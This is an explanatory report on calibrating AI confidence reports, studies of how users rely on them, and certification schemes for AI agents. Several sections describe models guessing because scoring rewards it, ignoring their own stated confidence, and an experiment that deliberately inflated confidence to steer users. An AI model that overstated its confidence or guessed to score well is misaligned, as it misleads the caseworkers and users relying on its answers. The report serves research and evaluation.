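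| 95% for the same 400, 80% for the same 100 | 0 | 0.0700 | 0.66 | 465 |
| 100% for right answers, 0% for wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 494 |

The Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination, and it rates the overconfident report slightly better than the constant one. But the overconfident report doesn't help the caseworkers either. They would follow the assistant on 100 answers because its stated 90% is higher than their own 85%, yet only 80 of those answers are right. If the figure were corrected to 80%, they would use their own judgement on those questions and get five more right on average.

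Cacioli's experiment produced a model with the opposite fault, decent discrimination but poor calibration. The experiment aimed to train Gemma to state a confidence that matched its results over ten samples. The first attempt failed because the training set included only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, which left almost no examples of low confidence. A second, unplanned attempt used all the questions and raised the AUC of stated confidence from 0.55 to 0.77. The model then reported a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the first group and 77% of the second, so its stated confidence was about 17 points too low in the first and 18 points too high in the second. The training also reduced its accuracy by 7.5 points.

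### Correcting overconfident figures

Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct overconfidence. In its original form, it divides the model's raw scores by a constant T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. For a single confidence figure p, the provider can divide the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by T and convert the result back into a probability. A temperature above 1 pulls every figure towards 50%. The provider chooses the T that best fits one set of graded answers, then checks it on a separate set.

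For the benefits assistant, the best-fitting temperature is about 1.37. It lowers a reported confidence of 98% to 94.5% and one of 90% to 83.3%, cutting the ECE from 0.044 to about 0.01. Because 83.3% is below the caseworkers' 85%, they would now correctly use their own judgement for those answers.

Other methods allow more complicated corrections. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. Isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls as confidence rises, which makes it more flexible but more likely to fit noise when there are few graded answers. Yeh and colleagues found that Platt scaling gave the most consistent improvement in their tests.

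The best correction method depends on the confidence measure being corrected. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested several measures on GPT-4o's answers to maths and medical questions. For a measure based on token probabilities, temperature scaling cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.131 to 0.040. For semantic entropy, which is not a probability, temperature scaling cut the ECE only from 0.67 to 0.43, while isotonic regression cut it to 0.05.

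None of these methods can improve how the system ranks its answers by confidence, so they can't fix a report that gives every answer 92% confidence. They also depend on the questions used to fit them. A provider that fits the temperature on simple income questions may still report too much confidence on disability questions. The provider should refit the temperature after any change to the model or the rules.

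### Declining to answer

A provider can also have the system abstain when its confidence is below a threshold. With corrected figures and a threshold of 85%, the assistant would answer 400 of the 500 questions, get 95% of those right and leave the other 100 to the caseworkers. As with refusals in a test, the provider should publish the share of questions the system answers and the share of those answers that are right.

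The best threshold for answering depends on the harm of a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. An answer with probability c of being right has an expected value of c − λ(1 − c), which is above zero when c is greater than λ/(1 + λ). If wrongly telling a client that she can't deduct her travel costs does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the assistant should answer only when its answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

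### Showing a set of possible answers

Conformal prediction gives the user a set of answers that includes the right answer at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. It is easiest to use when the possible answers form a fixed list. The provider first runs the system on n questions with known answers. For each question, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the right answer. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff. With 500 questions, this is the 451st score. For each new question, the system shows every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

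Suppose the cutoff is 0.85, so an answer needs a probability of at least 15% to be included. On the question about travel to a hospital appointment, the assistant assigns a probability of 78% to "no", 19% to "yes, in full" and 3% to "yes, in part". The caseworker would see the first two answers and could tell that the question needs checking.

The guarantee holds even if the system's probabilities are poor, though the sets will be larger and less helpful. But it requires the new questions to be exchangeable with the test questions, meaning that all of them could have come from the same pool in any order. Changing the eligibility rules or moving the system to an office whose clients have different problems would break this assumption.

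The guarantee also holds only on average. The sets could contain the right answer for 56% of disability questions and 93% of other questions, and the overall figure would still be 90%. To prevent this, the provider can calculate a separate cutoff for disability questions if it has enough graded ones.

### How well calibrated recent models are

The best models in recent tests state their confidence about as well as a careful person does on some kinds of question. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise calculation and the exact wording of books. A quarter were about facts the models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

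Someone who guessed at random and always reported 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. GPT-5 scored 0.117 with its standard amount of reasoning and 0.141 with less. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

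These scores don't rank models on calibration alone, because they also reflect accuracy. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of questions correctly and would have scored 0.143 by reporting 82.7% confidence every time. Its lower score shows that its stated confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Not every model was overconfident, since Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

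Results are much worse on very hard questions. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge, and models state a confidence with each answer. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page reports a version of calibration error that squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. (For the benefits assistant it would be 5.2 points instead of 4.4.) When the test came out in early 2025, models were right less than 10% of the time and had calibration errors above 80 points. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives Scale AI's figures from February 2026:

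| Model | Share right | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |

The leading model in August 2025 answered 25% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 50. Top accuracy had nearly doubled in six months, while the leading model's calibration error stayed the same.

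The test probably exaggerates how overconfident AI systems are. Its designers considered only questions that several leading models had already got wrong, and a system that is well calibrated on ordinary questions will look overconfident on questions chosen this way. Errors in the answer key also make systems look overconfident, because confident right answers are marked wrong. The encyclopedia article cites an investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, the Center for AI Safety released a cleaned-up version in September 2026 that replaced some easy questions with harder ones.

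Neither comparison includes the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The results also vary so much between tests that a provider cannot rely on a calibration figure from a public benchmark. The provider has to measure calibration on questions like those its own users ask.

### Words instead of numbers

Some providers prefer phrases such as "very likely", which sound more natural than percentages. These phrases work only if the reader and the system use them for the same probabilities. Duan and colleagues collected 115 such phrases from psychology research, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. They then calculated which probabilities best fitted GPT-4o's record of right and wrong answers on a set of science questions.

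| Phrase | Probability people give it | Probability that fitted GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |

A reader who took "very likely" literally would have expected far more right answers than the fitted figure implies. But the figures for single phrases are not very reliable. The value of zero for "likely" is hard to believe, and probably means the model seldom used the word on its own. The table also covers only one set of questions and a model from 2024.

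The broader finding, that models need their own mapping from confidence phrases to probabilities, has more support. On a set of school maths problems, the probabilities people assign to these phrases separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.41. Probabilities fitted to the model raised the AUC to about 0.6. A provider that wants to use phrases should therefore check how often answers with each phrase are right, just as it would with numbers.

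Yeh and colleagues propose a method that estimates a numerical confidence in an answer, corrects it with Platt scaling and looks up phrases that express the corrected figure. A second language model then rewrites the answer with those phrases. In tests with five models, this improved calibration by up to 58% on questions similar to those used for fitting. However, the tests used language models to rate how confident the rewritten answers sounded, and people might read them differently.

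### Decisions that ignore the stated confidence

A model can report low confidence in an answer and still give it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that a right answer would score one point, abstaining would score nothing and a wrong answer would lose between 0.1 and 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models almost never abstained, however high the penalty, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

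On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 10 or more, its decisions about whether to answer were consistent with its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Its score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, was −0.54. The score rose to −0.09 when the researchers made those decisions for the model, accepting an answer only if its stated confidence passed the threshold for that penalty. All ten models improved this way, but all still scored below zero, which is worse than answering nothing. Many wrong answers had a stated confidence high enough to pass the threshold.

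Providers should correct the confidence figures first and then enforce the threshold in the software around the model. Most of the ten models were small or inexpensive, and larger ones may respond better to penalties.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an influential paper written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, blames hallucination on the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining if it has any chance of success. Of ten prominent benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

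Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to an earlier stage, when a model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they predict that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. But it could still avoid giving false birthdays by saying "I don't know". Later training may also damage calibration. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers, but less so afterwards.

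They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions of existing benchmarks and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above t. With a target of 85%, a wrong answer loses 5.67 points. If the benefits assistant answers all 500 questions, it scores 460 − 40 × 5.67, or about 233. If it abstains on the 100 less certain ones, it scores 380 − 20 × 5.67, or about 267. Under ordinary scoring, the version that abstains would get 380 and the version that answers everything would get 460, so a buyer who compared only those figures would choose the one that guesses.

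The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't prove that scoring is the main reason models guess. Wang and colleagues also show that telling an already trained model the penalty has little effect. If Kalai and colleagues are right, developers would have to reward models for declining to answer during training as well as in the final test.

Some developers already publish results from tests that penalise errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge without web search. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and abstaining earns nothing, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, about the same as its predecessor, Mythos 5. The newer model abstained less often and gave more right answers, but also more wrong ones.

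A confidence target of 50% is too low for a benefits office whose caseworkers are right 85% of the time. With a 50% target, each wrong answer loses one point, so a model could score 0.57 by getting 57% of questions right and abstaining on the rest, or by getting 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. With an 85% target, the penalty rises to 5.67 points. The first model would still score 0.57, but the second would score −0.43. A buyer therefore needs the separate shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which Anthropic also publishes.

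## How users respond to reported confidence

People usually follow an AI system's answers more when it reports high confidence than when it reports low confidence, but in most experiments this has not made their final decisions more accurate. They often can't do better than the system on questions where it reports low confidence, and they seldom notice when the reported confidence is wrong. Confidence reports seem most likely to help people who have another way to find the answer, such as looking it up.

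### Better-placed trust, but no better decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment in which 72 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions. For each one, they saw eight facts about the person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and chose between their own prediction and an AI model's. Half the participants also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, and these figures were well calibrated.

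People who saw the model's confidence figures chose its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%. People who did not see them chose it about equally often at every confidence level. But the figures did not make people's final predictions more accurate. The model was right in 75% of cases and participants alone in 65%, and participants did worse than the model even where it was least confident. When the model's confidence was high, participants mostly agreed with it already, so the figures changed few decisions.

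The same could happen in the benefits office. Using their own judgement on the 100 answers marked 80% helps caseworkers only if they are more accurate than the assistant on those questions. If the questions were hard for them too and they got only 75 right, the office would end up with five fewer right answers because the reported confidence had led them to ignore the assistant.

### What people infer from the text

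Without a confidence figure, people have to judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. They showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They also calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities, but did not show participants this figure.

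The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did not do much better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, and generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging answers on it.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were more confident in an answer when the phrase expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A provider that makes its assistant's answers longer may therefore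 make caseworkers more confident in those answers without making the answers more accurate.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, by keeping only the responses in which the two matched. In this subset, people's confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at picking out wrong answers. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions still did not improve, because most participants knew too little about the subjects. When they rejected a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

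### "I'm not sure, but..."

A hedge, a phrase that expresses doubt, can improve people's answers if they can check other sources. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. In one group, half of these answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The table shows the researchers' estimates.

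| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced users' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but these could be due to chance. People without AI did best, and 93% of them reported searching the web, compared with 19% of those who saw AI answers without hedges.

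The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than others. The hedges helped because they made people more cautious about a system that was right only half the time. Similar caution could reduce accuracy in the benefits office, where the assistant is right more often than the caseworkers.

First-person hedges may also have made people doubt answers that had no hedge. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% in the group that saw no hedges. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system in future. Impersonal hedges had a more targeted effect, as people in that group agreed with 84.7% of answers without a hedge and 70.9% of those with one. Impersonal wording might therefore be the better choice if a provider's hedges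 are well calibrated. These comparisons are partly exploratory, and no one seems to have tested impersonal wording with calibrated hedges.

Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design advice, suggests using first-person hedges to reduce over-reliance. It warns that such measures can backfire and recommends that designers test them with a system's actual users.

Small changes in wording may also affect how users respond. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) recorded how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases.

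| Phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied on "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, as often as on "I'm fairly sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) adds to the evidence that language models choose such phrases poorly. It found their choices consistent but badly calibrated.

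### Marking words, steps or whole answers

A long answer may contain one doubtful claim among several sound ones, so marking that claim seems more useful than scoring the whole answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people and eight hard medical questions. As in the study by Kim and colleagues, the AI was right on half the questions and participants could check its answers online.

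The first group saw no uncertainty information, and the second saw a single score for the whole answer. The third saw each word shaded according to the model's uncertainty about it. The fourth saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.

Shading single words increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The diagram had no detectable effect on agreement, but it made people check the AI's answers less often. They clicked on the AI's links for an estimated 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group.

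More detail therefore did not make people more careful. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess the answer without outside sources, and one participant said there was no need to check because the AI had summarised all the key information. But the experiment can't show that the level of detail caused the differences, because the word scores came from token probabilities, the other scores came from the model's own statements, and the displays looked very different. The diagram also contained counterarguments, which might have affected checking on their own. The researchers add that the model was often overconfident when it was wrong, so the marks may have been a poor guide to its errors.

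Highlighting can also make people less interested in an answer. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search results on subjects such as vaccines and inflation to 4,927 people representative of US adults. Some results had low-certainty passages highlighted in orange, and some also had high-certainty passages highlighted in green. Both versions reduced people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them, though the reduction was smaller when green was included. People also clicked less and spent less time on highlighted results, instead of checking them more closely.

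Li and Aral did not measure whether people ended up better informed, so the loss of trust caused by marking uncertainty may have been good or bad. Reference links raised trust equally whether they were valid, broken or made up. A provider that judged its displays by user trust would therefore rate fake references higher than honest marks of uncertainty.

### Probabilities or explanations

Whether a probability is more useful than an explanation seems to depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people ten visual puzzles each, and people had to find the missing panel of a pattern. One group worked alone, and four groups saw an AI's answers, which were right on six puzzles. One of those four groups saw only the answers, and the other three also saw either a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability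 for each option.

People who saw probabilities solved 37.5% of the puzzles the AI got wrong, while people who saw written explanations solved 16.2%. Each group had only 20 people, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The explanations and probabilities also came from different AI models, so the two groups saw different mistakes. Overall accuracy was 24.6% for people working alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% in the four groups with AI, which did not differ significantly from each other.

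The result was reversed in an experiment using logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. The 80 participants received answers from ChatGPT-5, which were again 60% accurate.

| What participants saw with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
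| AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |

The AI-written explanation was significantly better than the alternatives, and only people who had it scored higher than the AI's own 60%. This is probably because a reader can follow a verbal argument and spot a bad step, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to check. The benefits assistant's answers are probably more like the logic questions, because a caseworker can compare the reasons it gives with the rulebook. Even with the best explanations, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

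Software can sometimes use probabilities better than people do. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI's top two probabilities were far enough apart, and kept the participant's answer otherwise. They based this on answers already collected from people who had seen probabilities, so the rule still needs to be tested with new participants.

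### When the reported confidence is wrong

An inaccurate confidence figure can mislead people who rely on it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and confidence score. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

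| AI's average confidence | How often people adopted its advice | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

An error of ten points in either direction removed around 40% of the benefit. Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of people with the overconfident AI noticed the problem, and most thought the confidence was about right. These effects on behaviour are stronger than Rechkemmer and Yin found in the speed-dating task, where higher confidence scores did not reliably make people follow the model more.

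In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. They lost trust in the AI's suggestions as well as its scores, although they could in principle have adjusted each score by ten points. They rejected more good advice, so their results did not significantly improve. Correcting the scores before users see them is therefore safer than publishing miscalibrated scores with a warning.

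### The case for exaggerating

If people underuse good advice, overstated confidence might improve their decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* with four tasks, such as dating paintings and detecting sarcasm. Participants moved a slider to show their answer and how sure they were, saw advice on the same scale and could then adjust their answer. The advice was really an average of earlier participants' answers. It was right 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the task, while people alone were right 64% to 73% of the time.

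The researchers first built a model of how people respond to advice, using data from 246 participants, who changed their answers only about half the time. They then looked for the adjustment that would make people's final answers most accurate, according to this model. If the original log-odds of the advice are A, the displayed confidence is:

1/(1 + e^−(α|A| + β))

Here α and β are constants. If both are 1, for example, a confidence of 60% becomes 80%, and 80% becomes 92%. Platt scaling has a similar form, but its constants are fitted to make confidence match accuracy.

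In a new experiment with 50 people per task, half saw the original advice and half saw the exaggerated version. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks, with larger gains where the advice was better. When the researchers repeated two of the tasks in Britain, accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with the exaggerated advice.

Suppose, for example, that caseworkers using the benefits assistant ignored a quarter of the 400 answers marked 95% and used their own judgement instead. They would get 370 of those questions right instead of 380. Marking the answers 99% might persuade them to follow every one, which would add ten correct answers. But if the provider also raised the confidence reported for the other 100 answers from 80% to 90%, and caseworkers followed those too, they would get five fewer of those questions right.

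Exaggerating a system's confidence therefore helps only where the system is more accurate than its users and they rely on it too little. The experiment by Li and colleagues shows that it can do harm in other cases. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use. They did not test experts, or what happens when people learn over time that the reported confidence is inflated. Showing users their own accuracy next to the system's is an honest alternative.

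### Fitting confidence to the user's own judgement

Even perfectly calibrated confidence can mislead a sensible user, because the user also has an opinion. The table shows an invented example of 400 answers from an assistant. Overall, the assistant is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence and on 80% of those it gives with 80% confidence.

| | Caseworker thinks the answer is right | Caseworker doubts the answer |
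|---|---|---|
| Marked 90% | 100 of 100 right | 80 of 100 right |
| Marked 80% | 70 of 100 right | 90 of 100 right |

Among the answers the caseworker doubts, those marked 80% are right more often than those marked 90%, even though she would naturally give more weight to the higher mark.

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) calls confidence "human-aligned" if this kind of reversal does not occur. It proves that with aligned confidence, a person can make the best possible decisions while trusting higher figures more. One way to ensure alignment is to calibrate the system separately for each level of the user's own confidence. In the example, the assistant would report 80% and 90% for the two groups of answers that the caseworker doubts. In data from four decision tasks, people made better decisions on tasks where confidence was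 aligned. This is consistent with the theory, but the tasks may differ in many other ways.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports a later experiment by the same researchers, in which about 700 people played a card-guessing game with an AI whose alignment the researchers controlled. People did better when alignment was higher, and recalibrating the AI's confidence to fit their own improved both alignment and performance.

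Using this method in an office would require asking caseworkers how sure they are, which takes time. The provider should ask before showing the assistant's confidence, because seeing it can change their answers. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moves towards the confidence an AI displays, and that this effect can last after the AI is gone. Telling people immediately whether their decisions were right reduced the effect.

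### Trials of prediction sets

Prediction sets, which list the possible answers instead of scoring one, have shown more consistent benefits. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people classified images and text. Those who saw conformal sets, which are longer when the model is less certain, were more accurate than those who saw fixed-size sets that contained the correct answer equally often.

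The advantage may be limited to hard cases. In an image-labelling experiment, Dongping Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared conformal sets with the model's single best answer and with a fixed number of top answers. On easy images, the conformal sets were no better and sometimes worse. They helped most with images unlike those the model was trained on, especially when the sets were small.

Restricting people's choices may also help. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2024) required some of their 2,751 participants to choose an answer from the set and let others overrule it. The restricted group was more accurate on average, even though its members could not give the right answer when the set left it out. Such a rule would be hard to justify in a benefits office, where a caseworker who knows the right answer should be able to give it. All three studies used classification tasks with fixed lists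 of answers, so they provide little evidence about open-ended questions.

### Why some studies found a benefit

The studies differ most clearly in how accurate people were without the AI. The table covers studies that compared a confidence display with either no display or the original confidence.

| Study and display | AI alone | People alone | Effect on people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: calibrated scores | 75% | 65% | None detected |
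| Kim and colleagues: first-person hedges | 50% | 74%, with web search | Up 9 points |
| Villavicencio and colleagues: three displays | 50% | Not tested | None detected |
| Cohen and colleagues: probabilities, visual puzzles | 60% | 25% | None detected |
| Cohen and colleagues: probabilities, logic questions | 60% | Not tested | None detected |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues: exaggerated confidence | 78% to 90% | 64% to 73% | Up 5 points in Britain |

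The two clear gains came from moving people towards whichever was more accurate, their own judgement or the system's. Kim and colleagues got people to rely less on a poor system, and Vodrahalli and colleagues got them to rely more on a good one. Neither result shows that people used confidence to identify the system's wrong answers. To show that, a study would need to use confidence that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and find that people correct more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

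Access to another source may not be enough by itself. Participants in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues could also search the web, but none of the confidence displays led them to check more, and one led them to check less. Some studies may also have been too small to detect real benefits. Zhang and colleagues had nine people in each version of their experiment, and Cohen and colleagues had 20.

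For the benefits assistant, a low confidence figure would probably be more useful with a link to the relevant rule. If looking up the rule let caseworkers correctly answer 95 of the 100 questions marked 80%, the office would get 475 of the 500 right, compared with 465 if caseworkers relied on their own judgement.

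## Obtaining a certificate and reading one

A buyer who wants more than the provider's word can ask for a certificate, a third party's written statement that a system or organisation meets named requirements. Kutz, Göbels and colleagues, in *KI-Zertifizierung und Absicherung im Kontext des EU AI Act*, distinguish certification from the many other ways to reduce risk, which don't require a third party. A certificate's scope and requirements determine what a buyer can learn from it. It may cover a company's procedures or the behaviour of a single product, and in either case it may not include an accuracy figure.

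### From application to certificate

The provider and the certifier first agree on the scope, exactly what the certifier will examine. For the benefits assistant, this might be version 3.1 with the October 2026 rulebook and the software that searches it, as used by trained caseworkers who ask single questions in English. More complex systems need a longer description. *Response to Consultation*, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent to an international body of financial regulators, lists prompts, memory, connected tools, permissions and the points at which a person must approve an action. AIUC argues that testing only the underlying model cannot show whether the finished system is properly controlled.

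The next step is to choose the requirements. Some are about procedures, such as having someone review reported errors every month. Others are about performance and need a pass mark. If the pass mark is 90% of all questions, the assistant passes with its 460 out of 500. But it would also pass with 450, even if it got half of the 40 disability questions wrong. If disability questions had a separate pass mark of 85%, which is the caseworkers' accuracy, the assistant would fail because it gets 75% of them right. The certifier could also require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 90%. The assistant would narrowly fail that requirement, because its interval starts at 89.3%.

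The provider then submits evidence, such as its system card, test results, error logs and written procedures. AIUC recommends records of the system's inputs, outputs, tool use and human approvals. It advises against relying on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect the steps the model took.

The certifier checks this evidence with tests, site visits or both. When visiting the assistant's provider, it could check whether anyone grades the 100 live answers a month promised on the card. In a test, it should use fresh questions and disclose how many attempts the provider had. An assistant whose true accuracy is 88% has about a 9% chance of scoring 90% or more on 500 questions. With three attempts, each on new questions, its chance of scoring that high at least once rises to about 25%.

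If the system passes, the certifier issues a certificate with issue and expiry dates. Until the certificate expires, the certifier carries out surveillance checks, which are usually smaller than the original assessment and can miss a decline. Suppose the assistant's accuracy had fallen to 85%, and the certifier asked it 100 questions with a pass mark of 88 correct answers. The assistant would still pass about one time in four. When the certificate expires, or after a major change to the system, the provider has to apply for recertification.

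### Accreditation

Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier is competent and independent. It usually comes from a national body, which assesses certifiers of management systems against the international standard ISO/IEC 17021-1 and certifiers of products against ISO/IEC 17065.

An accreditation covers only the standards it names. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a page from BSI, the British standards organisation, advertises audits for AIUC-1, AIUC's certification scheme for AI agents. The page lists accreditation by ANAB in the United States, RvA in the Netherlands and UKAS in the United Kingdom as one reason to choose BSI, but all three accreditations are for a different standard, ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC itself approves AIUC-1's auditors, as the security expert Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Buyers can look up a certifier in the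 accreditation body's public register and check that the entry names the standard on the certificate.

### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, including its policies, responsibilities and handling of risks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The certifier first reviews the documents and design of the management system, then examines whether the system works in practice. The certificate is valid for three years, with annual surveillance audits.

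An auditor might check that the assistant's provider has a procedure for investigating wrong answers and that staff follow it. The standard sets no minimum accuracy, so a provider whose assistant is right 70% of the time could hold the same certificate as one whose assistant is right 92%. The certificate still has some value, because a company that regularly reviews its errors is more likely to notice when accuracy falls.

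Even a management-system certificate has a scope. The organisation has to decide which AI systems to include and whether it is a provider or a user of each. A software company's certificate could therefore cover the AI it uses to screen job applicants but not the assistant it sells to cities.

### Certifying an AI agent: AIUC-1

The US startup AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with plans to offer insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

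*What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, describes how a company gets certified. The company first decides which agents to include, usually starting with those that could do the most harm. AIUC gathers evidence, looks for gaps and works with the company to fix them. AIUC then tests the agent, for instance by trying to make it state falsehoods, leak data or misuse its tools. Finally, an auditor such as Schellman examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the requirements. The process takes most companies four to eight weeks. According to Zeltser, AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the full audit takes place once a year.

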